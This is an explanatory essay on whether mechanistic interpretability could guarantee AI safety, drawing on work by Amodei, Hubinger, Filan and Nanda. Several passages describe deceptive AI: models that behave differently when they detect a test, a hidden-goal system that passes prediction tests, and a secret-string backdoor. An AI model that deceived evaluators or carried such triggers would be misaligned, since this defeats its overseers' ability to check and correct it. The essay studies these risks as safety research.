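# Would Understanding an AI System Be Enough to Guarantee That It Is Safe?

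## How the question arises

Neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and most other modern AI, are very large mathematical functions that learn from data. Developers can make them work without knowing how they work. Some researchers consider this ignorance a source of catastrophic risk, and those in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to remove it by reverse-engineering trained networks. If they succeeded, could designers who understood a system guarantee that it was safe?

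The answer affects when a company should release a system. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei expected inspections of a model's internals to become a key part of how the most capable models are tested and deployed. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so his expectation carries some weight. If a dangerous model could pass such an inspection, a company that relied on the result could release it believing it was safe. But if passing does guarantee safety, interpretability probably deserves much of the effort that now goes into other safeguards.

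Catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparable loss of humanity's power over its own future. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, report that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes such an outcome is often around 0.4% to 5% in groups such as AI researchers and forecasters. As far as they know, none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Lesser failures, such as a chatbot cheating on a task, matter here as evidence of what a more powerful system might do.

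A guarantee is a justified assurance, given before anyone deploys the system, that a stated kind of harm will not occur under stated conditions. It can be a proof, for example that no input within certain limits makes a controller issue a command above a certain value. It can also be a bound on probability, such as a chance of less than one in a million that the harm occurs in a year of use. A record of no harm so far is not a guarantee in this sense.

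Understanding an AI system is sufficient for safety if it guarantees that the system is safe, and necessary if the system cannot be safe without it. A condition can be necessary without being sufficient, as fuel is for a flight across the Atlantic. Understanding may not always be necessary, since a developer might keep a weak system harmless by isolating it, without understanding it.

### The powerful black boxes argument

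A black box is a device that people know only by what goes in and what comes out. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, set out the case for fearing powerful ones on the group's wiki in August 2024. As Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, present it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the argument has four steps:

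1. Until now, people have developed technology largely by understanding the mechanisms involved.
2. Developers make today's AI differently. They start with a random system and change it over and over toward the behavior they want, so they do not know which mechanisms the finished system uses.
3. A system whose mechanisms nobody understands is more likely to have unwanted effects than a well-understood one.
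4. If such a system is powerful, the unwanted effects may be catastrophic.

Grace and colleagues list two objections themselves. One challenges the history in step 1, because drug development seems to involve a good deal of trial and error with little knowledge of mechanisms. Grace and Young make the same point about the many biological products that people have used and improved. People also ran steam engines for a long time before thermodynamics explained them, according to Hyperdimensional's October 2026 essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*. If these examples hold up, ignorance of mechanisms is less new than step 1 suggests, though step 3 could still be true.

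The other objection is that, although the argument gives a reason to think the risk from AI is unusually high for a technology, an unusually high risk of ending humanity could still be tiny.

According to step 3, an opaque system is more likely to do serious harm than an equally powerful one that is well understood. A guarantee requires the well-understood system's chance of serious harm to be below some small limit fixed in advance, and step 3 sets no such limit. If the chances were 10% for the opaque system and 5% for the understood one, step 3 would be true, but a 5% chance of serious harm is not a guarantee of safety. So one can accept all four steps and still think that understood systems are dangerous. Getting from understanding to safety requires further premises, including that the explanation is complete and that designers act on what they find.

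Still, people come close to making the stronger inference. According to Hyperdimensional, if interpretability were solved, developers could turn down the parts of a model that cheat or deceive and watch the rest in real time, and many of the hardest problems of AI safety would be solved or at least much closer to being solved.

### How training produces a black box

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers, and adjustable values called weights (or parameters) set how much each earlier number counts. A large language model has billions of weights or more. They start out random, so at first the network produces gibberish.

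Training then repeats one small step an enormous number of times. A program feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program computes a score, the loss, which is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that really came next. The program uses calculus to find whether raising each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises with that weight, and *η* is a small step size. In later rounds, developers use similar updates to favor answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

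Any rule of grammar, fact about Texas or policy on lying that the network has is there because some setting of the weights lowered the loss, not because anyone wrote it down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software, in which a delivery app lets the customer tip the driver because a programmer added that function. Training a network is more like growing a plant on a trellis, where the grower chooses the species, the water and the light but not the position of each leaf.

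An AI system is called a black box even though its owners can read every number in it, because they lack a translation of those numbers into something a person can reason about.

Testing the outputs only partly solves this problem. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give identical answers on every test even if one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails under a distribution shift, meaning that the situations in use differ from those in training or testing. A network may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently during the test.

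### The tools for looking inside

Researchers first hoped to find one neuron per concept. They found some neurons like this in networks that classify images, including one that responds to cars. But in language models, most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores a concept as a combination of neurons and reuses the same neurons in other combinations. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat," 1 and 3 mean "chair," and 2 and 3 mean "bread." Researchers call such a pattern of activity a feature.

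A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that finds such patterns. It takes the activity of one layer as a long list of numbers and learns to rebuild that list as a sum of patterns from a very large dictionary. Training pushes it to use only a few patterns at a time, which tends to yield patterns that people can name. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million are a small fraction.

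Some of this picture is now in dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main job, often with minor related ones. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi calls this an important advance but rejects the conclusion that interpretability is about to be solved. Knowing what each part does is not enough to know how the parts work together.

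Circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, are meant to supply that. When a user asks Anthropic's model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin." When Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic had traced only a few circuits, largely by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

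A probe takes less work. It is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activity. In another of Astral Codex Ten's toy examples, a researcher gets a three-neuron network to process cats in many contexts and finds that the activity averages (0.8, 0, 0.35). If later activity points in nearly the same direction, the network is probably processing cats again. A probe can show that the information is present, but the network might not use it.

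Researchers test whether a feature inside a model affects its behavior by steering, which means altering the model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic once turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects behavior, but it does not explain the behavior. Barez and colleagues warn against equating the two, because a successful intervention supports a much weaker claim than a precise account of the mechanism does.

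### The hope of intelligible machines

People wanted AI they could understand long before any of these tools existed. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who knew enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to stop them from flooding the castle. Boden asked how to write programs that would tend to keep control in human hands, and part of her answer was that programs should be "intelligible and explicit." Her claim was modest, since she said only "tend to," and it concerned programs that people write line by line.

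Boden's words reappear in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to the essay, a common view is that testing a black box gives some confidence, and that a design people can inspect allows further kinds of checking, up to mathematical proof that a program meets its specification (a statement of what it should and should not do). But the most capable methods, including neural networks, tended to be the least transparent. MIRI suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones more transparent.

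A system of 200 logical rules may be easy to read, but in the same essay MIRI wondered whether one with 100,000 would be. The essay also quotes the computer scientist John Fox, who warned in 1993 that formal methods are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards. Reading the program more closely does little to reveal hazards the specifier missed. In the years that followed, opaque methods became dominant, and the half of MIRI's suggestion that survived was to examine how these systems work after they are built.

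Amodei's essay is the best-known statement of that program. In it, Amodei attributes many of the risks of AI to opacity, because developers who cannot see what produces a model's behavior cannot rule out that it is deceptive or seeks power. The long-run aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. Detecting most problems is well short of a guarantee. Amodei does not call it one, and acknowledges that researchers who knew every concept and circuit in a model would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk.

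*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post that Amodei's essay helped to prompt, argues that interpretability is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though its writer once thought it was. By then researchers were already discouraged. Astral Codex Ten recounts how methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025, and how different teams mapping the same model produced different maps. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Smith (2025), Neel Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution they could measure.

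Anthropic has since made a similar turn. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on December 3 that the company's interpretability team had long aimed mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it has moved much of its effort to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words. The 2027 goal was about catching problems, so in a way the team has kept that goal but made it depend less on complete understanding. Catching problems has also become harder because, as Lindsey notes, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an outside reader to check.

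In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that the prevention of risks can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists interpretability among the areas that would get more resources as a result. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, understanding is one of several conditions, and it does little good if the developers release the model despite what they find.

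In a survey published the same month, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They observe that many studies in the field assume mechanistic understanding directly implies safer systems, and that this assumption is "largely untested." Their question is about making systems safer, which is a much weaker standard than guaranteeing safety.

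## Kinds of understanding, and the argument that the strongest would be enough

Designers who say that they understand an AI system may mean any of five things: that they know how they trained it, that they have found some of its features and circuits, that they have a complete account of its internal computations, that they can correctly predict what it will do in untested situations, or that they know what it aims at. Designers can have some of these kinds of understanding without the others, and each supports different conclusions about safety. The differences are easiest to see in a network small enough for researchers to have reverse-engineered it.

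### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 100 plus 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 past a full turn. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest for testing.

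The network learned a method based on rotation:

1. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, which amounts to placing the number on a circle.
2. It combines the two numbers using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The result is the point on the circle that stands for the sum. Going past a full turn leads back to the start, so no separate step has to subtract 113.
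3. For each possible answer *c* from 0 to 112, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores with some weighting, and gives the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, nearly as much as the correct one. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Adding the scores from different frequencies therefore makes the correct answer stand out.

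To test this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, and the network's performance fell to the level of guessing. When they deleted the other frequencies instead, its performance improved slightly.

### What each kind of understanding lets a designer conclude

AI companies know how they trained their models. But a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, as the philosopher Creel (2020) notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*: the one that guides the learning and the one the system ends up with. A few thousand passes into its training, the addition network answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on other questions, because it had memorized answers. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. The training procedure was the same throughout, so someone who knew only the procedure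 could not have told which of the two networks they had.

Changing the settings can also change the mechanism. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers who did this got networks that performed the same task in qualitatively different ways. A designer who knows the training procedure does know which behavior it rewarded. Statistics can also put a limit on the average error, but the limit doesn't hold under a distribution shift, when the situations in use come from a different source than those in testing.

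Partial mechanistic understanding, which means knowing some of a network's features and circuits, can show that the network contains a certain mechanism. But safety claims are more often about absence, for example that a network contains nothing that would make it deceive its users, and a designer has to account for the whole network to support such a claim. A designer can also be misled by finding something that is really in the network but hardly matters. For example, the first layer of the addition network represents numbers at six frequencies, but later layers make significant use of only five.

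Failing to find structure in a network also doesn't show that there is none. Researchers who studied networks trained to multiply modulo a prime saw every frequency in use and concluded that the mechanism was harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this spread of frequencies to the method of analysis. Modulo the prime, every nonzero number can be written as a power of one fixed base, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Analyzing the network in terms of these exponents reveals only a few frequencies, as with addition, and shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

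A complete mechanistic account would cover every internal computation that produces the network's behavior. Creel separates three things such an account might include: which algorithm the system carries out, how the code carries it out, and what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. Knowing one does not guarantee knowing another. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, which someone can miss even if they understand the program perfectly.

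It is hard to say when an account is complete. Nanda and colleagues described the addition network as fully reverse-engineered. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers still could not explain how one layer turned its inputs into its outputs, though they could describe both. The paper explains that layer in a close variant of the network. It reports that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate an integral.

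A designer with a complete account of a system can explain why it produced a given output and can in principle work out its output for any other input, though doing so may be far too much work in practice. The rules of chess, for example, are a complete account of the game, but people who know them perfectly still cannot tell who will win from most positions.

Predictive understanding is the ability to say correctly what a system will do in situations nobody has tried. The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation helps connect it with mechanism. In his view, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if its causes had been different, so a person who can explain something can answer what-if questions about it. The rotation method does well by this standard, since it implies which frequencies the network can lose without harm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating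 Explanations*, similarly value explanations that succeed on data nobody had when they devised the explanation. But an explanation can answer some what-if questions and not others, and the important ones for catastrophe, such as what a system would do if nobody could stop it, are hard to test.

Some situations are impossible to create in a test. Daniel Filan (2020) gives an example in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When he wrote it, nobody could find the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A system could behave well until it sees those factors and then behave differently, and no tester could have shown them to it.

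A developer can also predict a system without knowing its mechanisms. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, points out that a developer could train a second, similar model and watch what it does, which produces no additional understanding. Designers do not need to predict everything, however. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that people often use AI because they want something they could not have predicted. Predicting whether any of the system's behavior will be catastrophic would be enough to rule out a catastrophe.

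Knowing a system's aims allows a different kind of prediction. An amateur playing a strong chess program can predict that they will lose, but not which moves the program will make. Designers who knew a system's aims could likewise predict what it would tend to bring about without knowing how. They could rule out that it was trying to cause a catastrophe, but they would not know whether it might cause one by accident or as a side effect of pursuing something harmless.

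Filan wants developers to be able to determine both whether a system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. Behavioral tests are better suited to the first question. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger argues that such tests would probably be fine for assessing capabilities, but assessing alignment (whether the system has the aims its designers want) probably requires looking at mechanisms. A reader's comment under an earlier post by Hubinger explains the difference. If developers train a system further on a task, holding back lowers its score, so training pushes it to do its best. But a system that only pretends to have good aims gets the same score as one that has them, so training doesn't expose it.

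Looking for aims inside a network requires knowing what they look like there. Filan concedes that researchers still lack satisfactory computational definitions of terms such as "optimization" and "belief." The addition network has no aims in any useful sense.

### A guarantee that needs no understanding

A computer can run the addition network on all 12,769 possible inputs in moments. If every answer is right and the hardware works, the results prove that the network adds correctly. This proof requires no knowledge of circles or frequencies. Yip and colleagues say that checking every input in this way provides "zero understanding" of how the layer they studied works. So understanding is not necessary for a guarantee about this network.

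Nobody can run a chatbot on every possible input. If its vocabulary has 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts that are 20 words or fragments long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A guarantee therefore has to cover inputs that nobody has run, which is why understanding the system looks attractive.

Even the proof about the addition network covers only arithmetic, not what will happen if an engineer connects the network to something else. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan (2022) distinguishes understanding how a model works from using it to understand a phenomenon. One of Sullivan's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighborhoods. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind. After enough moves,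 the board is segregated. Anyone can understand this model completely, but it explains why a real city is segregated only if there is evidence that people there move for such reasons. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty."

Sullivan writes about models that scientists use to study the world, so applying the idea to safety is an analogy. But designers of an AI system face a similar gap, since they might know exactly what text the system will produce without knowing what people will do after reading it.

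### The argument for sufficiency

The best case that understanding is enough assumes designers with both a complete mechanistic account and the ability to predict from it. It has five premises:

1. The designers' explanation covers every internal computation that produces the system's behavior.
2. From this explanation they can correctly predict how the system will behave in the situations it will meet, including situations that nobody has tried.
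3. If any of that behavior would be catastrophic, they will recognize this.
4. If they foresee a catastrophe, they can and will either repair the system or refuse to deploy it.
5. If the system is safe when considered alone, it remains safe when it interacts with other systems.

It follows that no system these designers deploy will cause a catastrophe. Suppose one did. If the system's own behavior was catastrophic, the designers would have predicted that behavior, recognized the danger, and either repaired the system or withheld it. If its own behavior was harmless and the catastrophe came from its interactions with other systems, the fifth premise is false. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject at least one premise.

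If the premises are certain, the argument is a proof. If they are only probable, even a good argument can fall far short of a guarantee, because it shows only that the chance of a catastrophe is at most the sum of the chances that each premise fails. Five premises that each have a 1% chance of failing give an upper bound of 5%. To get that bound down to one in a million, a designer needs the five premises to have an average chance of failing of at most one in five million.

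### Refusing to deploy

The fourth premise requires only that the designers be able to leave the system switched off, even if they cannot repair it. Drug regulators can similarly reject a harmful drug without knowing how to make a better one. Critics sometimes object that finding a flaw does not help if nobody can fix it, but this objection assumes a stronger premise.

Filan's post relies on this point. Filan wants understanding to act as a "filter" that keeps dangerous systems from being deployed, and does not claim to know how to build a safe one. Systems have to be judged before deployment because a dangerous one might do its damage before anyone could react. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, had a similar hope, according to Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Developers would inspect what a system had learned and, if they found something dangerous,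 discard the system and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, a second try at a golf shot.

With complete understanding, this works however rarely training produces a safe system, but it may not work if the inspection is imperfect. Suppose that nine in ten training runs produce a dangerous system, and that the inspection passes every safe system and 1% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 safe systems and 9 dangerous ones pass, so about 8% of the systems that pass are dangerous. If only one run in 1,000 produces a safe system, about 91% of the systems that pass are dangerous. An inspection that catches 99% of dangerous systems is not much of a guarantee unless training usually produces safe systems.

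Even with perfect inspection, rejecting unsafe systems protects people only if a system cannot do serious harm during training or testing. It also doesn't guarantee a useful system, because designers could satisfy the premise by rejecting every system they build.

Designers also have to be willing not to deploy a dangerous system. Filan assumes that developers who can easily check for disaster will do so and won't deploy a system that fails the check, since catastrophes are usually bad for developers too. In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes, who develops tests for dangerous AI capabilities, gave two likely reasons why someone might deploy a catastrophic system. They might wrongly think it safe, or they might know the risk and feel that a competitor would otherwise do something dangerous. Being able to tell which systems are dangerous prevents the first mistake.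 It also eases the competitive pressure if the tests are concrete enough for rivals to agree on what to do when a system fails, but the rivals still have to agree. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) criticize the more general habit of treating the ability to see into a system as the ability to govern it.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah thought it unlikely that developers would avoid a catastrophe by understanding a dangerous system, detecting the danger and holding the system back. In a comment under Filan's post, Shah listed other ways to avoid one, such as laws against building powerful AI, and considered all of them more plausible. The main reason was cost. Shah thought that an understood system might cost 100 times as much as a black box, even if the work of understanding a network grew only in proportion to its size. This is a good reason to doubt that designers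 will ever have the understanding that the argument assumes, but it leaves open whether such understanding would be sufficient.

### Making understanding a condition of release

Hubinger has made the fullest case for turning the idea into a standard. The case starts from the worry that a capable model may try to deceive its developers in any test they run. Checking for deception would then mean outwitting the model, which could be harder than training an honest one in the first place. Hubinger proposes evaluating the developers instead, by asking them to show that they understand what sort of model they got and why they got it. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. Behavioral tests would continue, but Hubinger thinks they cannot guarantee safety by themselves once models are good at hiding deception.

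Scaling the requirement in this way fits Sullivan's later argument, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more transparent a model has to be. If Sullivan is right, an explanation that is good enough for a spam filter may be far from good enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Hubinger admits that nobody knows how to prove that they understand a model, and doubts that there is yet a clear example of a model understood well enough to catch its dangerous failures. Existing methods of checking an explanation have loopholes. Causal scrubbing, for example, replaces the internal activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's behavior stays the same. An explanation that treats every part of the model as relevant to everything would pass, because it leaves nothing to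 replace. Hubinger also wants the standard for understanding to cover the worst case, since an explanation that holds on average over ordinary inputs may fail on the rare input that leads to disaster.

Three months later Alex Turner, another safety researcher, proposed a more definite test in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (Turner, 2023). Developers would have to predict a language model's output without running the model. For each of perhaps a few hundred prompts supplied by the government, they would estimate the probability of every possible next word, and their average error would have to stay below a fixed limit. Turner at first presented passing this test as a sufficient condition for deploying a powerful language model.

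Hubinger answered with the counterexample of a superintelligent system with a secret goal that imitates web text for as long as this is useful to it. The developers could predict its output on the test prompts just by being good at guessing how web text continues. They could therefore pass the test without knowing what the system would do once it saw a good opportunity to act against them. Turner replied that precise predictions might still reveal a lot about a model's internal structure, but agreed that the test was not sufficient and withdrew the claim.

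Other readers found simpler problems. One suggested that a developer could train a model to behave very simply unless the prompt begins with a secret string, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Another pointed out that the rule, read literally, would let developers deploy a model they can reliably predict will cause harm. Turner agreed that the test was meant to cover only predictability. The argument for sufficiency also has a separate premise about recognizing harm, which Turner's test doesn't cover.

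Several researchers defend parts of the argument without claiming that understanding is enough. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, want developers to design models for interpretability from the start, but they accept that mechanistic interpretability alone cannot solve alignment. The Alignment Research Center is working on the step from explanation to prediction. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, it hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and to use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. The estimate also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive. If the project succeeds, the result would resemble a bound on probability and would be only as good as that description.

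### When the claim becomes true by definition

The argument that understanding is enough for safety is hardest to dispute if "understanding a system" means correctly predicting every outcome of deploying it, including how other systems will respond. Designers with this understanding would know whether releasing the system would end in catastrophe. They would then only have to recognize the outcome as a catastrophe and refuse to deploy the system. But this definition makes the claim useless as advice, because designers cannot establish that they understand a system without first establishing whether it is safe.

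The same thing can happen after an accident. If people take every catastrophe as proof that the designers did not understand their system, then no catastrophe can count against the claim that understanding guarantees safety. Similarly, good drivers never crash if anyone who crashes no longer counts as a good driver.

To avoid this, the definition of understanding has to rest on things that designers can establish before they know the outcome. Filan similarly wants "structural" definitions of terms such as "agent," which refer to facts about a system that are easily accessible before anyone runs it. A mechanistic account is a claim about such facts, and researchers can test it by interfering with the network, as Nanda and colleagues did. Designers can also build a record of successful predictions in situations they can stage safely.

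The remaining claim, which could be false, concerns designers who have a complete mechanistic account of a system and have correctly predicted its behavior in every situation they could stage. The claim is that they can also predict its behavior in the situations they could not stage accurately enough, and will act on those predictions reliably enough, to keep the chance of a catastrophe below a limit fixed in advance.

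## Why knowing how a system works does not tell designers what safe behavior is

Designers who had a complete account of a system's internal computations and could correctly predict everything it would do would still have to judge whether that behavior was acceptable. The account contains no standard for judging it. The argument that understanding is enough to guarantee safety assumes that designers who foresee a catastrophe will recognize it as one.

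The network that adds on a clock with 113 hours shows this on a small scale. Given 100 and 50, it answers 37. An engineer who wanted clock arithmetic will call the answer correct, while one who wanted ordinary addition will call it a bug. They can agree about every weight, angle and frequency in the network and still disagree about whether 37 is the right answer, because they want different things from the network.

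### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality tend to begin with statements about what is so and then move, without comment, to statements about what ought to be so. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce an "ought" from an "is."

Scholars still argue about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading was that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises, a thesis some philosophers call Hume's Law. A complete description of an AI system contains only factual premises, so if Hume's Law holds, no conclusion about how the system ought to behave follows from the description alone.

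Not everyone accepts the law. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that if a watch keeps time badly and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. But this inference depends on knowing what a watch is for. We also know what a spam filter is for, but the purpose of a general-purpose AI system is much less clear, because people use it for thousands of things its designers never listed.

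On a more modest reading of Hume, people first get their ideas of virtue and vice by reacting to facts with approval or disapproval, and can then use those ideas to draw moral conclusions from facts. Designers of AI systems already believe that it is wrong to kill people, so if they learn that a system will kill people, they can condemn it without any further philosophy. They can therefore judge a system they understand despite the gap between "is" and "ought", but they have to supply the moral standard themselves, and that standard can be incomplete or mistaken even if they understand the system perfectly.

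### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." One of his examples is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under those rules but leads to the country's destruction.

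In a less dramatic example, a program runs a bottle factory to maximize production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have read the whole program without finding a fault in the code, because it did what the programmer wrote it to do, but it took no account of sales.

Wiener also worried about opacity, because he expected that designers would not effectively understand how learning machines reach their conclusions. But he treated this as a separate danger from a badly chosen purpose. Understanding the bottle program better would not have changed its purpose, and would have helped only an owner who thought to compare that purpose with the state of the market.

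### Meeting the specification and having the right one

Engineers routinely separate these problems. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's handbook for systems engineers, says that verification shows "the product was done right" and validation shows "the right product was done."

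NASA's *Product Verification* gives a sample requirement that a pilot must be able to reach all the controls in a cockpit, and the chapter on validation mentions the expectation that the pilot can read them in low light. If nobody wrote that expectation into the requirements, a cockpit whose controls were within reach but unreadable at night would pass verification and fail validation. NASA acknowledges that this sometimes happens to whole systems, causing delay and extensive rework.

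Complete understanding of a system is most useful for verification. If the specification sets a maximum value for a controller's commands, someone who knows every computation in the controller can in principle establish whether a command will ever exceed it. Formal safety proofs are this kind of verification. Understanding also helps with validation, because one validation method NASA lists is predicting mathematically how a design will perform before it is built.

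But designers have to compare the predictions with some standard of what the system should do. NASA asks the people who will use the product, preferably while they operate it in realistic conditions, and keeps talking to them from the early stages of design. If the product fails, the engineers may have to renegotiate with the customer what it should do. This works well for cockpits, because pilots can say what is wrong and can test a mock-up without risking a crash. It works less well for a system that could cause a catastrophe, because a realistic trial may itself be dangerous and the system affects everyone.

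### A loss with nothing hidden

A small calculation shows how a fully transparent program can do harm. Suppose a delivery driver has ten hours to split between driving (*x* hours) and resting (*y* hours). The true value of a split is √*x* + √*y*, so both matter, and each extra hour of either adds less than the hour before. The company measures only driving, and its scheduling program maximizes √*x*.

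| Driving (*x*) | Rest (*y*) | Measured score (√*x*) | True value (√*x* + √*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) raises the measured score from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16, a 29% loss that comes entirely from leaving rest out of the score. The designers can read every line of this program and predict the final schedule exactly, but if they never considered rest important, they will think that schedule is the best possible one.

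Testing could easily mislead them. If the company starts at (1, 9), the program helps at first, and a trial that stopped at (5, 5) would look like a complete success. Nearly two-thirds of the loss after that point comes with the last hour.

### When leaving something out is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved general results of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as possible.

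Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that its objective includes. That would raise the objective, so the world would not yet have settled. In the delivery example, this is why rest falls to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad, since the omitted attribute might matter very little.

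A second theorem gives two conditions under which a robot that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually bring people below any level of value, however low. First, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The delivery example does not meet the second condition, because nobody can rest for fewer than zero hours.

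Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two of the four they reward, and the site always ends up worse than it started.

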